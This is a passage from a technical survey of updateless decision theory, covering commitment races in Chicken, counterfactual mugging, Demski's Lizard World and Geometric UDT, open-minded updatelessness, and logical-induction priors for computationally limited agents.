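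Whether predicting an opponent's move helps or hurts depends on the game. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that can calculate its opponent's move wins every time. Prediction is a handicap in Chicken because the best reply to an aggressive move is to give way, which rewards the opponent for making the move.

A rough guess about an opponent can have the same effect as a perfect prediction. Soto counts thinking about what an opponent might do, or even about the game's basic incentives, as a very coarse simulation of the opponent. An agent that has only begun to think about Chicken may suspect that more thought would convince it that the other driver will go straight, which would lead it to swerve. Judging by its current vague beliefs, it may do better to commit to going straight before it thinks any further.

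UDT encourages this reasoning because it judges policies by beliefs the agent had before it learned anything about its opponent. Demski argues in *Conceptual Problems with UDT and Policy Selection* (2019) that this works well against updateful agents, which take the UDT agent's policy as given and choose the best response to it. Two UDT agents, however, end up in what Demski calls "a race to make the most uninformed decision". Each has to choose a policy, which is harder than choosing an action, with less time and information. Two separate agents also have no reason to start from the same prior, which is what lets a single agent coordinate with its other possible selves.

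A commenter defended UDT by arguing that clever drivers have no reason to become reckless to exploit a UDT agent if it is known to crash into such drivers. The commenter's formal version of UDT searches for proofs about what each action would yield. Dai asked the commenter to imagine being a human with far less computing power, playing Chicken against this program. Dai would go straight, expecting the program to prove this and swerve. To carry out its threat to crash, the program would have to ignore what it had proved about the human, which requires logical updatelessness.

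### Learning everything and then deciding what to ignore

Soto argues that learning and strategic commitment trade off for every piece of information. If an agent's actions depend on a fact, it can respond well in situations where the fact matters, but others may be able to exploit this dependence. For instance, knowing a digit of pi helps in a quiz about pi, but an agent that always acts on that knowledge will refuse to pay in counterfactual mugging. An agent that knew it would need the digit only for the quiz could calculate it, answer the question and then forget it, but agents usually don't know which situations they will face.

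Yudkowsky objected that an updateless agent never needs to avoid information, since it can learn a fact and still do what its past self would have wanted. Soto agreed. The trade-off is about whether the agent's actions will depend on the fact, not whether the agent knows it. The agent has to decide this using its prior, and agents with different priors may decide in ways that lead to a collision.

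Soto argues that an agent can't avoid the trade-off by learning everything first and then deciding which facts to use. If this decision depends on everything the agent has learned, others can already exploit that dependence. If it doesn't, the agent chose in advance what to ignore, and so is being updateless.

In Chicken, suppose the agent looks at the other car and then decides whether to ignore what it saw. If the other car's steering wheel is gone, ignoring this would cause a crash, so the agent swerves. An opponent who foresees this will throw out the wheel. Having a separate part of the program look at the car and report only harmless facts does not help, because the agent can infer from a missing report that the wheel is gone.

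The argument allows rules that use some facts and ignore others. An agent could decide in advance to swerve for a driver whose steering has failed, but not for one who threw the wheel out on purpose. It could then study the other car as closely as it liked without giving anyone a reason to throw out a wheel. But it would have to adopt the rule before looking, and if its prior were wrong about how other drivers would react, the rule could lead to a crash. Soto accepts that good rules may exist for the priors real agents have, but does not accept that one rule works for every prior.

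### Partial commitments

Soto has also described the range of commitments between ignoring everything and ignoring nothing. Here, an agent updates on a fact if its actions would have been different had the fact been different. Suppose there are three facts the agent might learn:

- p: whether the other driver has thrown out the wheel
- q: whether the road is icy
- r: whether a distant digit of pi is even

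A commitment is a set of facts that the agent will not let affect its actions. Three facts, p, q and r, give 2³ = 8 possible sets. An agent that commits to the empty set is completely updateful, while one that commits to {p, q, r} does the same thing whatever it learns. UDT does not require the agent to ignore all three facts, since the best policy according to its prior might be to ignore the wheel but still slow down on ice.

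An agent that commits to {p} is more updateful than one that commits to {p, q}, because the second agent also ignores q. But neither {p} nor {q} is more updateful than the other, since an agent that ignores only the wheel still responds to ice, while one that ignores only the ice still responds to the wheel. There is therefore no single scale of updatelessness on which agents could agree on a midpoint. The sets instead form a lattice, meaning that any two have a smallest set containing both and a largest set contained in both. For {p} and {q}, these are {p, q} and the empty set.

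Real agents can choose only among commitments that a program can express. There are infinitely many facts an agent might learn, so there are uncountably many sets of those facts. Programs are finite strings of symbols, so there are only countably many of them, and most sets of facts have no program that picks them out. An agent can commit to ignoring a finite list of facts, everything except a finite list, or whatever fits some rule it can compute.

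The agent also has to choose its rule before it has thought of all the facts the rule will cover. A rule that rejects every message containing the word "dare" is easy to predict but crude. Running a copy of the agent's full reasoning on each message would distinguish between messages better, but the agent can't easily foresee what the copy will reject, and the copy may react to the information the agent wanted to ignore. Open-minded updatelessness is a proposal about which kinds of information the agent should still respond to.

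### A CDT agent among UDT agents

UDT agents can do worse than others even when nobody is racing to commit. Dai calls one such case 2TDT-1CDT, after a version in which two agents follow timeless decision theory and one follows CDT. In *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, Yudkowsky (2016) considers a larger version in which 99 agents follow logical decision theory (his umbrella term for UDT and similar theories) and one follows CDT.

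Suppose the 99 agents follow UDT and the remaining one follows CDT. Each agent plays one prisoner's dilemma against every other agent, without knowing which one follows CDT. As before, mutual cooperation gives each player 2, mutual defection gives each player 1, and if only one player defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. The UDT agents reason alike, so each expects the other 98 to make the same choice it does. Each would get 98 × 2 = 196 by cooperating and 99 × 1 = 99 by defecting, so they cooperate. The CDT agent defects against all of them and gets 99 × 3 = 297.

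In a large population where a share u of the agents follow UDT, a UDT agent gets 2u per game on average by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates if u is above 1/2. A CDT agent then gets 3u + (1 − u) = 1 + 2u, which is 1 more than a UDT agent gets. The CDT agent therefore has no reason to adopt UDT, although one of the main arguments for UDT is that agents following other theories would want to become more like UDT agents.

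Yudkowsky replies that the CDT agent benefits from being different from the majority, not from following CDT. An agent with a slight variant of the majority's algorithm would do just as well in the tournament if its choices were not linked to theirs. Yudkowsky also questions whether the tournament is fair. If one of the 99 defected, the other 98 would defect against it, but the CDT agent can defect without this happening. Still, Yudkowsky concedes that such examples technically refute the claim that logical decision theories succeed on every fair problem where CDT does, and on some where CDT fails.

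If a slight change in the algorithm can break the link between agents' decisions, UDT agents written by different programmers cannot count on each other to cooperate.

### Commitments that depend on the other's program

Agents that can read each other's programs can cooperate without thinking alike, because each can commit to cooperating only if the other has made the same commitment. This makes mutual cooperation stable in a prisoner's dilemma, as *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025) explains, but the agents have to reveal their strategies or source code, which may be impractical. If the agents in Yudkowsky's tournament can read each other's programs, the CDT agent loses its advantage, because the others can recognize it and defect.

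In Chicken, an agent could discourage aggressive commitments with a conditional policy. A commenter on *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* suggested sometimes going straight even against a driver who has thrown out the wheel. If the agent does this with probability s, the other driver's expected payoff is 4 × (1 − s) + 1 × s = 4 − 3s. When s is above 1/3, this is less than the 3 that each would get if both swerved, so a driver who foresees the policy has no reason to throw out the wheel. Soto asked why the other driver would not respond by punishing the agent for its idea of fairness. The policy works only if the opponent adapts to it rather than trying to make the agent adapt.

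Conditional programs can also fail to coordinate. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) describes two AI assistants scheduling a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to one user and 1 to the other, the second reverses these values, and the third is worth 1 to both. If the assistants choose different slots, both users get 0. Each user may expect the other's program to insist on its favorite slot but yield to a program that never gives way. Both users then submit programs that never give way, and the meeting doesn't happen.

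DiGiovanni and colleagues propose adding a renegotiation step. Each program works out what would happen if both followed their original instructions. If the result is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, they carry it out. Otherwise, they follow the original instructions. In the scheduling example, both could name the third slot. An outcome is efficient if neither player can do better without the other doing worse. Under certain assumptions about the players' beliefs, including that nobody will punish a willingness to renegotiate, each player can secure at least its lowest payoff among the efficient outcomes. This minimum is 1 in the scheduling example and 2 in Chicken with the payoffs above, so the drivers would avoid the crash but might not get 3 each.

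The players in this model submit their programs at the same time and can read each other's programs perfectly. The model does not establish whether they would agree to take part. An agent that has already committed to an unconditional demand cannot renegotiate, so the method prevents a collision only if the agents adopt it before they start racing to commit.

### How often the trade-off matters

Soto mentions unpublished work on algorithms whose updateless policies are fairly easy to compute and eventually earn good payoffs. These results assume that few pieces of information are harmful to learn. That may be reasonable for an agent that deals mostly with its physical surroundings, but it is harder to defend for an agent among opponents who try to predict it.

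*UDT1.01 Essential Miscellanea* identifies a related assumption behind the view that putting off a decision never hurts. The assumption is that choosing an action now is worth no more than the agent expects its later self to judge that action to be worth. This assumption fails against an opponent who can see commitments made now but cannot predict later choices. In a game of Chicken, such an opponent swerves for a driver who has already thrown out the steering wheel, but not for one who will decide at the last moment to go straight.

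Soto also suggests that agents who stake everything on their prior may not last, and compares them to gamblers who maximize expected wealth. Suppose a gambler can repeatedly bet any part of their money at even odds, with a 60% chance of winning. Betting everything maximizes expected wealth, but the chance of having any money left after 20 rounds is 0.6^20, or about 1 in 27,000. The Kelly rule, which maximizes the long-run growth rate, is to bet 20% of their money each time. Similarly, an agent that always commits in Chicken does very well against opponents who give way and badly against those who don't, while one that waits never crashes.

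But agents that always give way may lose most of their resources to those that commit, and Soto is unsure which effect is stronger. The payoffs for Chicken suggest that both types could survive. If a share q of a population commits and the rest wait, committing earns 4 − 3q on average and waiting earns 3 − q. If the more successful type becomes more common, the population settles where these averages are equal, with half the agents committing. If the payoff for a crash is −100 instead, only about 1% of agents commit.

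## Can an updateless agent recover from a bad prior?

A driver who commits to going straight in Chicken relies on possibly mistaken beliefs about other drivers. Agents that learn from what they see can usually correct such mistakes. A UDT agent can also do this in cases like the two coins in a bag, where the best policy according to its prior is to bet as the evidence suggests.

A bad prior becomes a problem when what an agent does in one possible situation affects its payoff in another. A UDT agent then weighs the two situations by their prior probabilities, even if it has since seen that one of them is false. If the prior gave the false one far too much weight, no observation will reduce that weight.

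*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* (Wyeth, 2025) argues that updatelessness makes a bad prior much more damaging. A UDT agent honors every commitment it would have made at some earlier time, but the theory's supporters disagree about how early. On the strictest view, that time is before the agent existed, because others may have reasoned about its code when deciding whether to create it. The agent then chooses its commitments knowing only what pure reason can establish about the universe.

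Logical updatelessness weakens even that foundation, because the agent also keeps its early beliefs about mathematics. Wyeth objects that it may follow a stupid strategy forever because it was once wrong about math. For example, suppose an early error leaves an agent 95% sure that a digit of pi is odd, when it is in fact even. If Omega bases a counterfactual mugging on this digit, paying $10 looks worth

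0.05 × (−$10) + 0.95 × $100 = $94.50,

and the agent would be willing to pay anything up to $1,900. It will still pay long after it has calculated the digit correctly. Errors like this are likely if the prior comes from a logical inductor's first few days, when its prices can be arbitrary. Wyeth allows that a carefully constructed prior might make nearly all commitments look bad until the agent is clever enough to judge them, but prefers a theory in which the agent commits itself using everything it currently knows.

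### The same coin every week

Demski's essay *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024) tests the theory with a repeated game. Omega tosses a coin once. It lands heads, and Omega asks for $10 every week, forever. If the coin had landed tails, Omega would have paid $100 each week that the agent would have paid on heads. Demski assumes that the agent can afford the payments and discounts the future, which keeps the totals finite. Under the prior, paying has an expected value of $45 each week before discounting, so UDT recommends paying every time.

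After 100 weeks, the agent has given up $1,000 to benefit a possible self it knew all along did not exist. Demski expects many readers to feel foolish by this point, and even more foolish if Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin.

One reader pointed out that the game resembles a single mugging in which Omega asks for a recurring payment, and Dai thought UDT handled the game well. Repetition multiplies the cost and the possible reward by the same factor and gives the agent no new information about the coin, so anyone who accepts the original argument for paying has little reason to stop. Demski conceded that the example mostly persuades people who already share the intuition.

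### Lizard World

Demski's other example works even if the reader has no doubts about counterfactual mugging. Suppose an agent's prior gives it a 50% chance of living on Earth and a 50% chance of living in Lizard World. The lizards value updateful behaviour for its own sake, and they give the agent a reward R if its policy is to refuse to pay Omega on Earth. Paying is worth $45 on Earth, so under the prior a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $45 and a policy of refusing is worth 0.5 × R. If R is more than $45, UDT recommends refusing.

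Even overwhelming evidence that the agent lives on Earth makes no difference. If the prior probability of Lizard World is only one in a million, a reward worth about $45 million is still enough. Lizard World works like No-mega, the predictor who rewards agents for refusing to pay Omega, but an imaginary world might reward any kind of behaviour.

The usual claim that a UDT agent pays Omega depends on the assumption that nothing else in its prior bears on the decision. This would be true of an agent whose prior contained only Omega's game, but a real agent has to learn which problem it faces, so it needs a broad prior. Demski mentions Solomonoff's prior, which covers every world that a program can generate and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Such a prior includes many strange worlds, some of which may reward or punish what the agent does on Earth.

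Dai asked why this was a special problem for UDT. An ordinary Bayesian agent might think it likely that a god who never intervenes on Earth will reward it after death for not eating apples. It would then avoid apples all its life. In both cases, a reasonable prior would presumably give the strange hypothesis a low probability. Dai thought it was up to philosophy to work out what a reasonable prior is, and did not think the problem had much to do with learning.

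Demski replied that updateful agents have several defences that UDT lacks. Evidence can lower the probability of a god who dislikes apples, but for UDT only the prior probability of Lizard World counts. People can also correct an updateful agent's estimates of how good its options are, but this does not change the weights in a UDT agent's prior. A preference for simple hypotheses helps against a god who takes a special interest in one planet. It helps less against lizards, because they may reward behaviour in many worlds, so the hypothesis does not have to single out Earth. Demski accepts that if utilities have an upper limit, lizards who spread their rewards over many worlds may have less to offer for behaviour on Earth. But they could avoid this by rewarding only agents that refuse in every world.

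Another commenter suggested that strange worlds might cancel out, since for every world that rewards an action there may be another that punishes it. The agent's choice would then depend on the difference between their probabilities. With rewards of $45 million, the probability of the worlds that favor refusing would have to exceed that of the worlds that favor paying by about one in a million. Demski doubted that everything would cancel but settled for the weaker claim that, unless someone designs a broad prior to avoid the problem, possibilities the agent has ruled out will often influence it more than what it knows about its own world.

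### Letting old evidence count

One remedy is to let the agent update after a delay. Let P_t be the beliefs it would have at time t if it had updated on all its observations. Under a condition Demski calls Eventual Learning, the agent at time t follows UDT with the prior P_f(t), where f(t) increases without limit. Demski intends f(t) to grow more slowly than t.

For example, let f(t) = t/10, with time in weeks. An agent that sees a coin land heads in week 10 keeps paying Omega until week 100, when its prior starts to include the result of that toss. If Omega tosses a new coin every week, the agent never has to stop paying. In week 1,000, it acts on its beliefs from week 100, when it had learned that Omega's coins are fair but not how the week-1,000 coin would land. Its evidence against Lizard World also eventually affects its decisions. The choice of f is as arbitrary as it is in Demski's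 earlier proposal to select a policy using the early prices of a logical inductor.

An agent that foresaw the weekly game would want to bind itself to keep paying after week 100, so Eventual Learning gives the agent a reason to modify itself, which UDT was supposed to remove. Demski answered that a UDT agent with a broad prior would probably modify itself anyway, out of ignorance. Demski presents Eventual Learning only as a way to show that a UDT agent can refuse to learn, not as a requirement of rationality.

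The alternative is to keep UDT and restrict the prior, so that UDT eventually gives the same advice as it would under any of the later beliefs P_n. This means limiting how much the agent's payoff in one possible world can depend on what it does in another. Nobody knows whether a prior can do this and still be rich enough for the agent to learn that it is in a counterfactual mugging. If reality has no such limit, the restriction also makes the agent believe something false. Demski compares the restriction to the common assumption in learning theory that the environment contains no fatal traps. That assumption is false of the real world, but without it exploration may not be rational.

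Demski's *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* argues that UDT's reason for departing from the best action in the current situation is good only if its prior is good. This answers a possible defense of UDT, that it departs from that action only when it has a good reason. An agent can also expect someone else's beliefs, or its own later beliefs, to be more accurate than its current ones. It can't simply adopt them, because it doesn't yet know what they are.

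### Thinking of something new

Macé, Clifton and Kollin, in *Open-minded updatelessness* (2023), had already proposed a more limited way to revise a prior. They consider agents that have failed to think of some possibility, rather than thought of it and judged it unlikely. Commitment races make such omissions more likely. A closed-minded updateless agent keeps to its plan when a new possibility occurs to it. An open-minded one works out what prior it should have started with, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the policy that is best by this revised prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

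In their example, Alice plays Chicken against a driver who predicts her perfectly and moves first. She loses 10 in a crash, 1 if she gives way, and nothing if only the other driver swerves. A normal driver swerves if Alice's policy is to always go straight. A "crazy" driver always goes straight. If crazy drivers have a prior probability of p, always going straight has an expected value of −10p. Giving way to anyone who goes straight is worth −1, because both kinds of driver will then go straight. So she should give way if p is above 1/10.

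Suppose Alice has never thought of crazy drivers, so she plans to go straight. To her surprise, the other driver goes straight too, and she realizes he might be crazy. She revises her prior to include crazy drivers, but she does not condition it on having just seen a driver go straight. If she decides she should have given crazy drivers a probability of 1/2 from the start, she swerves. If she decides on 1/20, she goes straight, because always going straight is worth −0.5 by that prior. An updateful agent would swerve in both cases to avoid the crash.

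A normal driver can exploit this. If he foresees that the thought of crazy drivers will make Alice swerve, he can go straight to make her think of them, and she loses 1 to someone who would otherwise have given way. She could avoid this by ignoring new possibilities whenever considering them would let someone exploit her. But if the right prior for a crazy driver is 1/2, going straight has an expected value of −5, compared with −1 for swerving. Macé and colleagues show that an agent cannot in general both follow the best policy by its revised prior and avoid being exploited in this way. They prefer an agent that follows that policy and risks exploitation.

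Their proposal helps when a prior leaves out possible worlds, but here the prior gives Lizard World too much weight. Solomonoff's prior already includes every world that a program can generate, so an agent that uses it won't be helped by becoming aware of more worlds. Macé and colleagues also suggest that agents should plausibly be able to reconsider their commitments when they discover better principles for setting priors, but they leave open what those principles are. The term has since broadened, and LessWrong's *Open-Minded Updatelessness* applies it to attempts to let some probabilities change without fully updating on evidence.

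Demski supports this wider use with a thought experiment about designers who know exactly what people value and can build a UDT system, but still have to choose its prior. They would like to use humanity's own prior but don't know precisely what it is, so they would want the system to find out and update on the answer. Demski thinks people are in the same position, since they are still working out which prior they endorse. Soto objects that an opponent might exploit this kind of update as easily as any other, so one can't assume it is safe.

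### Puppies and rainbows

Slepnev, who posts on LessWrong as cousin_it, questioned whether learning such facts requires any departure from UDT. Suppose opening one envelope gains $100, opening another loses $10,000, and a long calculation would reveal which is which. A UDT agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the right envelope. An agent without enough time leaves both closed, since opening one at random would lose $4,950 on average.

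The discussion led to an example in Demski's *Geometric UDT* (2025). People are about to build a superintelligent machine. They know that they ultimately value either puppies or rainbows, and consider the two equally likely. A universe full of rainbows is worth 100 if they value rainbows, and a universe full of puppies is worth 90 if they value puppies, because puppies are harder to make. Either universe is worth nothing if they value the other thing. Within three seconds of starting up, the machine will know whether it is in rainbow-world, where people value rainbows, or in puppy-world.

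If each set of values concerns only the world where people hold it, the best policy is to make whatever people turn out to value. This policy is worth 0.5 × 90 + 0.5 × 100 = 95, while always making rainbows is worth only 50, so a UDT agent should act on the evidence.

But people who value puppies might also care about puppies in a world where people value rainbows instead. Demski calls hypotheses that people have such values "nosy neighbors". A world can contain facts about what would have happened in another world, even if that other world does not exist. Someone in puppy-world might run a detailed simulation of rainbow-world, and mathematics arguably includes a description of both. If people's values extend to such facts, utility in their world can depend on what the machine would have done in the other.

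Suppose the two worlds count equally under both hypotheses. A policy of always making rainbows is then worth 200 if people value rainbows and nothing if they value puppies.

| Policy | Values confined to one world | Values covering both worlds |
|---|---|---|
| Always make puppies | 45 | 90 |
| Always make rainbows | 50 | 100 |
| Make what people value | 95 | 95 |
| Make what people do not value | 0 | 95 |

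When the values cover both worlds, UDT recommends always making rainbows, even after the machine learns that people value puppies. Giving hypotheses with such values zero probability would avoid this, but Demski thinks human values may really cover both worlds.

### Bargaining between hypotheses

Demski instead treats the choice of a policy as a bargain between the hypotheses in the prior, H_1, H_2 and so on. If there is no agreement, the machine follows the updateful policy, π_b. Otherwise, it follows Nash's solution, which maximizes the product of the gains over this fallback:

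π* = argmax over π of Π_i [E(u | H_i, π) − E(u | H_i, π_b)].

The symbol Π_i means multiplying the gains for all the hypotheses. In another version, Demski raises each gain to the power of the hypothesis's prior probability, so the result depends less on how the prior is divided into hypotheses. With two equally likely hypotheses, both versions pick the same policy. A commenter on *Geometric UDT* noted that two large losses also have a positive product, so the machine must consider only policies that do at least as well as the fallback under every hypothesis.

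A policy's value can be written as a pair of numbers, the first for the case where people value puppies and the second for the case where they value rainbows. When values cover both worlds, the updateful policy is worth (90, 100). In either world, replacing all the puppies with rainbows subtracts 90 from the first number and adds 100 to the second. Every mixture of puppies and rainbows therefore lies on a line from (180, 0) to (0, 200), which passes through (90, 100). Moving along this line raises one number only by lowering the other, so bargaining changes nothing and the machine makes what people value. Under the prior, this is worth 95, 5 less than always making rainbows.

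A bargain becomes possible if the two hypotheses differ about where making things is most valuable. Suppose that, if people value rainbows, rainbows in puppy-world are worth 150 to them instead of 100, and everything else stays the same. UDT recommends always making rainbows, which is now worth (0, 250). The updateful policy is still worth (90, 100).

Since rainbows are worth more in puppy-world and puppies are worth 90 in both, the machine can improve on the fallback by making its rainbows in puppy-world and its puppies in rainbow-world. If it fills a share a of puppy-world with rainbows and everything else with puppies, the policy is worth (180 − 90a, 150a). The product of the gains is

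(90 − 90a) × (150a − 100),

which is largest when a is 5/6. The result is (105, 125), better than the fallback under both hypotheses.

An efficient policy like this one also maximizes expected utility under some prior, so Geometric UDT is still a form of UDT. In this example, a suitable prior assigns a probability of 5/8 to people valuing puppies. Demski calls such a prior "fair" and contrasts it with the "honest" prior of 1/2, which can lead the machine to ignore people's actual values completely.

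Strangely, however, under this bargain the machine fills people's own world with puppies if they value rainbows. They are better off only because they care about the rainbows it would have made in a world that does not exist.

### What bargaining leaves unsolved

Whether Geometric UDT pays Omega depends on how one divides the prior into hypotheses. If a single hypothesis covers both results of the toss, paying is worth $45 more than refusing, so the agent pays. If heads and tails are separate hypotheses, paying costs the heads hypothesis $10 and brings it nothing, so there is no bargain. Demski recognized in 2024 that the side that pays gets nothing in return, but thought some payments might be part of a larger deal. For example, if another predictor made the reverse offer on the same coin, the agent could agree to pay $10 and receive $100 whichever way the coin lands.

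Demski had also sketched a bargain over repeated muggings, in which each side is left with no money if they fail to agree. Suppose the agent has $50 and Omega will ask for $10 five times. If the agent's policy is to pay k times, it ends up with 50 − 10k dollars on heads and 50 + 100k on tails. The product of these amounts is largest when k is 2, at 30 × 250 = 7,500. The agent therefore pays twice and then stops, whereas UDT would have it pay all five times.

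Lizard World also remains a problem. If the lizards reward something harmful, such as destroying crops on Earth, the fallback guarantees that the agent does at least as well on Earth as an updateful agent would. But the lizards in Demski's example reward updateful behaviour, and the fallback already earns their reward. If Lizard World counts as a hypothesis of its own, paying Omega would leave the agent worse off there, so the rule against losses prevents the agent from paying, however improbable Lizard World is.

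Bargaining fails if two hypotheses have opposite values. Suppose there is a small chance that people want as much noise in the universe as possible, and a small chance that they want as little as possible. Any change in the noise is better under one of these hypotheses and worse under the other, so an acceptable bargain must give both a gain of zero. The product of all the gains is then zero, even for a policy that improves on the fallback under every other hypothesis, so the formula scores that policy and the fallback equally. Demski expects machine learning to produce such pairs often. If every hypothesis has an exact opposite, any policy that improves on the fallback under one hypothesis is worse under another. Demski suggests bargaining only within a coalition of hypotheses that very probably includes people's real values, but has not worked out how to choose the coalition.

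Slepnev rejected the starting point, arguing that always making rainbows was right. If both hypotheses value the two worlds equally, there is no point in finding out which world one is in, and rainbows take fewer resources to make. On this view, the answer seems wrong only because people don't really follow fixed probabilities about what they value. They want to follow a good process for working that out, and they should have built the machine to do the same.

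Demski agrees that the machine should make rainbows if "half puppies, half rainbows" fully describes what people want. But if the phrase describes their uncertainty about what they really value, Demski argues that Geometric UDT is better by their real values, whatever these are. This is true compared with an updateful machine, since no hypothesis can lose from the bargain, but not compared with UDT. In the original example, people who value puppies get 90 from Geometric UDT and nothing from UDT, but people who value rainbows get 100 from Geometric UDT and 200 from UDT.

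## What would an updateless theory for computationally limited agents need?

Bargaining can limit the harm from a bad prior only if the agent can work out what each policy is worth under each hypothesis. An agent that has to guess the results of its own calculations can't do this reliably. In the last part of *Understanding Trust*, Demski and colleagues describe the properties such an agent's beliefs would need for it to follow UDT. They build on logical induction, which gives a limited agent probabilities for mathematical claims but does not give UDT a usable prior. They call their ideas preliminary, and the most important ones are conjectures.

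### Recovering from arbitrary beliefs

A logical inductor's early prices can be almost anything, so commitments based on them are arbitrary. Demski and colleagues want the agent to act as if it had updated on its calculations whenever that is advantageous. UDT already acts as if it had updated on its observations in any branch where the agent's response makes no real difference to the other branches or to any branch's probability.

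The same condition can make a bad prior about mathematics harmless. Suppose an early error leaves an agent 95% sure that a distant digit of pi is odd. After it calculates the digit, someone will offer it an even-money bet of $10. In the branch where the calculation gives an even digit, betting on "even" adds 0.05 × $10 = $0.50 to the policy's value, and betting on "odd" subtracts $0.50. The error makes both amounts small but does not change which bet is better, so the agent bets on "even". In counterfactual mugging, the same error makes paying look worth $94.50, because the agent's response to an even digit also affects the odd branch.

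The bet goes well only if the agent's early beliefs defer to its later ones. If the agent initially expected the digit to be odd even when its later calculation gave "even", it would bet on "odd" in that branch too. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a logical inductor learns to trust its later beliefs more than its current ones. But an inductor takes time to learn this, and UDT would start from prices set before then.

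How much mathematics the agent should take into account also depends on Omega. In the earlier mugging on whether a random number near 10^1000 is prime, suppose the number has passed eight rounds of Rabin's test, which leaves about 0.035 composites for every prime.

If Omega rewards the agent only for composites that also pass eight rounds, the agent pays $10 for each prime and receives 0.035 × $100 = $3.50 in return, so it should refuse. If Omega ignores the test and rewards the agent for every composite, the agent should pay, because there are about 2,300 composites for each prime. The same distinction determined whether the agent should pay in the version of the mugging where it watched demonstration flips of a coin. When the uncertainty is about a calculation, Demski and colleagues do not yet know how to guarantee that an agent will reason this way, partly because it is unclear what the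 branches are.

### Beliefs as observations

When an agent is uncertain about the world, the decision problem includes a set of possible observations. Thinking can change an agent's beliefs without producing any of these observations, so two agents that have seen the same things can have different beliefs because one has thought for longer. Demski and colleagues therefore treat the agent's whole belief state as its observation. A policy then assigns an action to every complete list of probabilities the agent might end up with.

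The policies in *Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* also took an inductor's later prices as input, but the early inductor compared complete programs, much as UDT 1.1 compares complete policies. UDT 1.0 instead has to evaluate a single entry in a policy, such as "if I have exactly these beliefs, I pay".

This creates a problem of size, because a logical inductor has prices for only finitely many sentences on any given day. A sentence that lists all those prices has to include every priced sentence, so it is longer than any of them and has no price. There are also far more possible lists than prices. If an inductor has prices for 1,000 sentences and rounds each price to one of 11 values, there are up to 11^1000 possible lists. A short phrase such as "the prices I will have tomorrow" doesn't help, because an agent using UDT has to weigh the alternatives and the phrase doesn't spell them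 out.

An agent with more computing power could avoid the difficulty. In *Seeking Collaborators* (2024), Demski describes the reflective oracles that Jessica Taylor, Paul Christiano and Benja Fallenstein developed. With such an oracle, a computation can look ahead to the output of any computation, including itself, so an agent can have beliefs about itself and others like it. But such an agent trusts its later decisions only because it can foresee them in detail, which the Vingean Principle was meant to avoid. This kind of computation also does not seem feasible in our universe.

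### Turning price changes into Bayesian updates

Sam Eisenstat proposed Bayesian logical induction as a solution to the size problem. Eisenstat did not publish it, but Demski and colleagues describe it in an appendix. It converts a logical inductor with daily prices Q_1, Q_2, Q_3, ... into a second one with daily prices P_1, P_2, P_3, ..., which change from day to day by conditioning.

1. Start with an inductor whose prices obey the basic rules of probability every day. A tautology such as "A or not A" costs $1. If two sentences contradict each other by their logical form, the price of "one or the other" is the sum of their prices.
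2. On each day, call a sentence "small" if some trader in the market buys or sells it, and "large" otherwise. Nobody trades the large sentences, so one can reprice them without giving any trader a way to exploit the market. For this to work, the number of small sentences has to grow faster than any polynomial in the number of days.
3. Write out the price lists the inductor might have on each later day, rounding the prices so that there are finitely many lists. The rounding must become finer quickly, or the new prices could violate the logical induction criterion. A sentence that contains such a list is large on any day the list could describe.
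4. Keep the original prices of the small sentences, apart from the rounding.
5. For any later day m and any list L, set the probability of a sentence φ, given that L is the list for that day, to the price that L gives φ:

   P_n(φ | Q_m = L) = L[φ].

   If the condition includes lists for several days, use the latest.
6. Choose probabilities for tomorrow's possible lists that make today's price the average of tomorrow's prices:

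   P_n(φ) = Σ P_n(Q_{n+1} = L) × L[φ], summed over the lists L.

If the inductor's list tomorrow is L, the new probability of φ will be L[φ]. By step 5, this is also the probability the agent gives φ today, conditional on tomorrow's list being L. The change is therefore a Bayesian update on the agent's observation of its own new prices. The process that publishes theorems must eventually publish this observation too.

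For example, suppose the price of "the digit is even" is 60 cents today and there are two possible lists for tomorrow. One prices the sentence at 90 cents and the other at 10 cents. If the first list has probability x, step 6 requires

0.9x + 0.1(1 − x) = 0.6,

so x is 0.625. If the inductor then arrives at the first list, conditioning raises the agent's probability from 0.6 to 0.9. Real lists contain many sentences, and the same probabilities have to balance the price of every one of them.

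An updateless agent could use these probabilities to plan for thoughts it has not yet had. If Omega offers a counterfactual mugging based on this digit, the agent can consider a policy of paying when asked, regardless of which list it later arrives at. By today's prices, the policy is worth 0.6 × (−$10) + 0.4 × $100 = $34. The later list determines which part of the policy the agent carries out, as the coin toss does in the original problem.

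However, the conditions have a trivial solution, which is to assign probability 1 to the list that matches today's prices and 0 to all the others. Today's price is then the average of tomorrow's possible prices, but the agent gives no chance to any change in price. In the example, the agent would be certain that the price will stay at 60 cents and would have no basis for planning what to do at 90.

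The inductor's beliefs about small sentences would probably contradict this certainty, because its prices do change and it has to learn this about itself. A trader could correct an inductor that kept pricing small sentences as if nothing would ever change, but no trader deals in the large ones. Demski and colleagues therefore think Eisenstat's proposal imposes some sensible conditions on large sentences but is incomplete.

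Demski's *Coherent Care* (2026) mentions a more general technique, superconditioning, that can represent almost any change of belief as a Bayesian update in a larger space of possibilities. The main restriction is that no probability may rise from zero. Describing an agent's changes of belief as Bayesian is therefore not enough for UDT, which also needs the probabilities in the larger space to reflect what further thought is likely to show.

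Demski and colleagues also want to avoid the rounding in step 3, so they propose replacing the sum in step 6 with an integral over all price lists. For each list, the integral uses the probability that tomorrow's prices will lie within a distance ε of it, in the limit as ε goes to zero. Their formula should also divide this probability by the size of the region around the list. The probability usually shrinks with ε, so without that division the whole integral tends to zero.

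### Conditioning on one's own policy

UDT 1.0 also has to estimate utility on the assumption that its policy assigns action a to list L. It needs values for

E_p(u | π*(L) = a),

and the condition is another large sentence. The agent may have good small beliefs about what its behaviour leads to. For example, it may have learned that Omega gives nothing to agents that refuse. To use this knowledge, it has to apply it to the exact belief state in the formula, although the market has never priced a sentence about that state.

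Martín Soto proposed a condition called universal instantiation. To the extent that an agent believes a general claim, it should believe every instance, including instances that are large sentences:

P(φ(c)) ≥ P(for all x, φ(x)).

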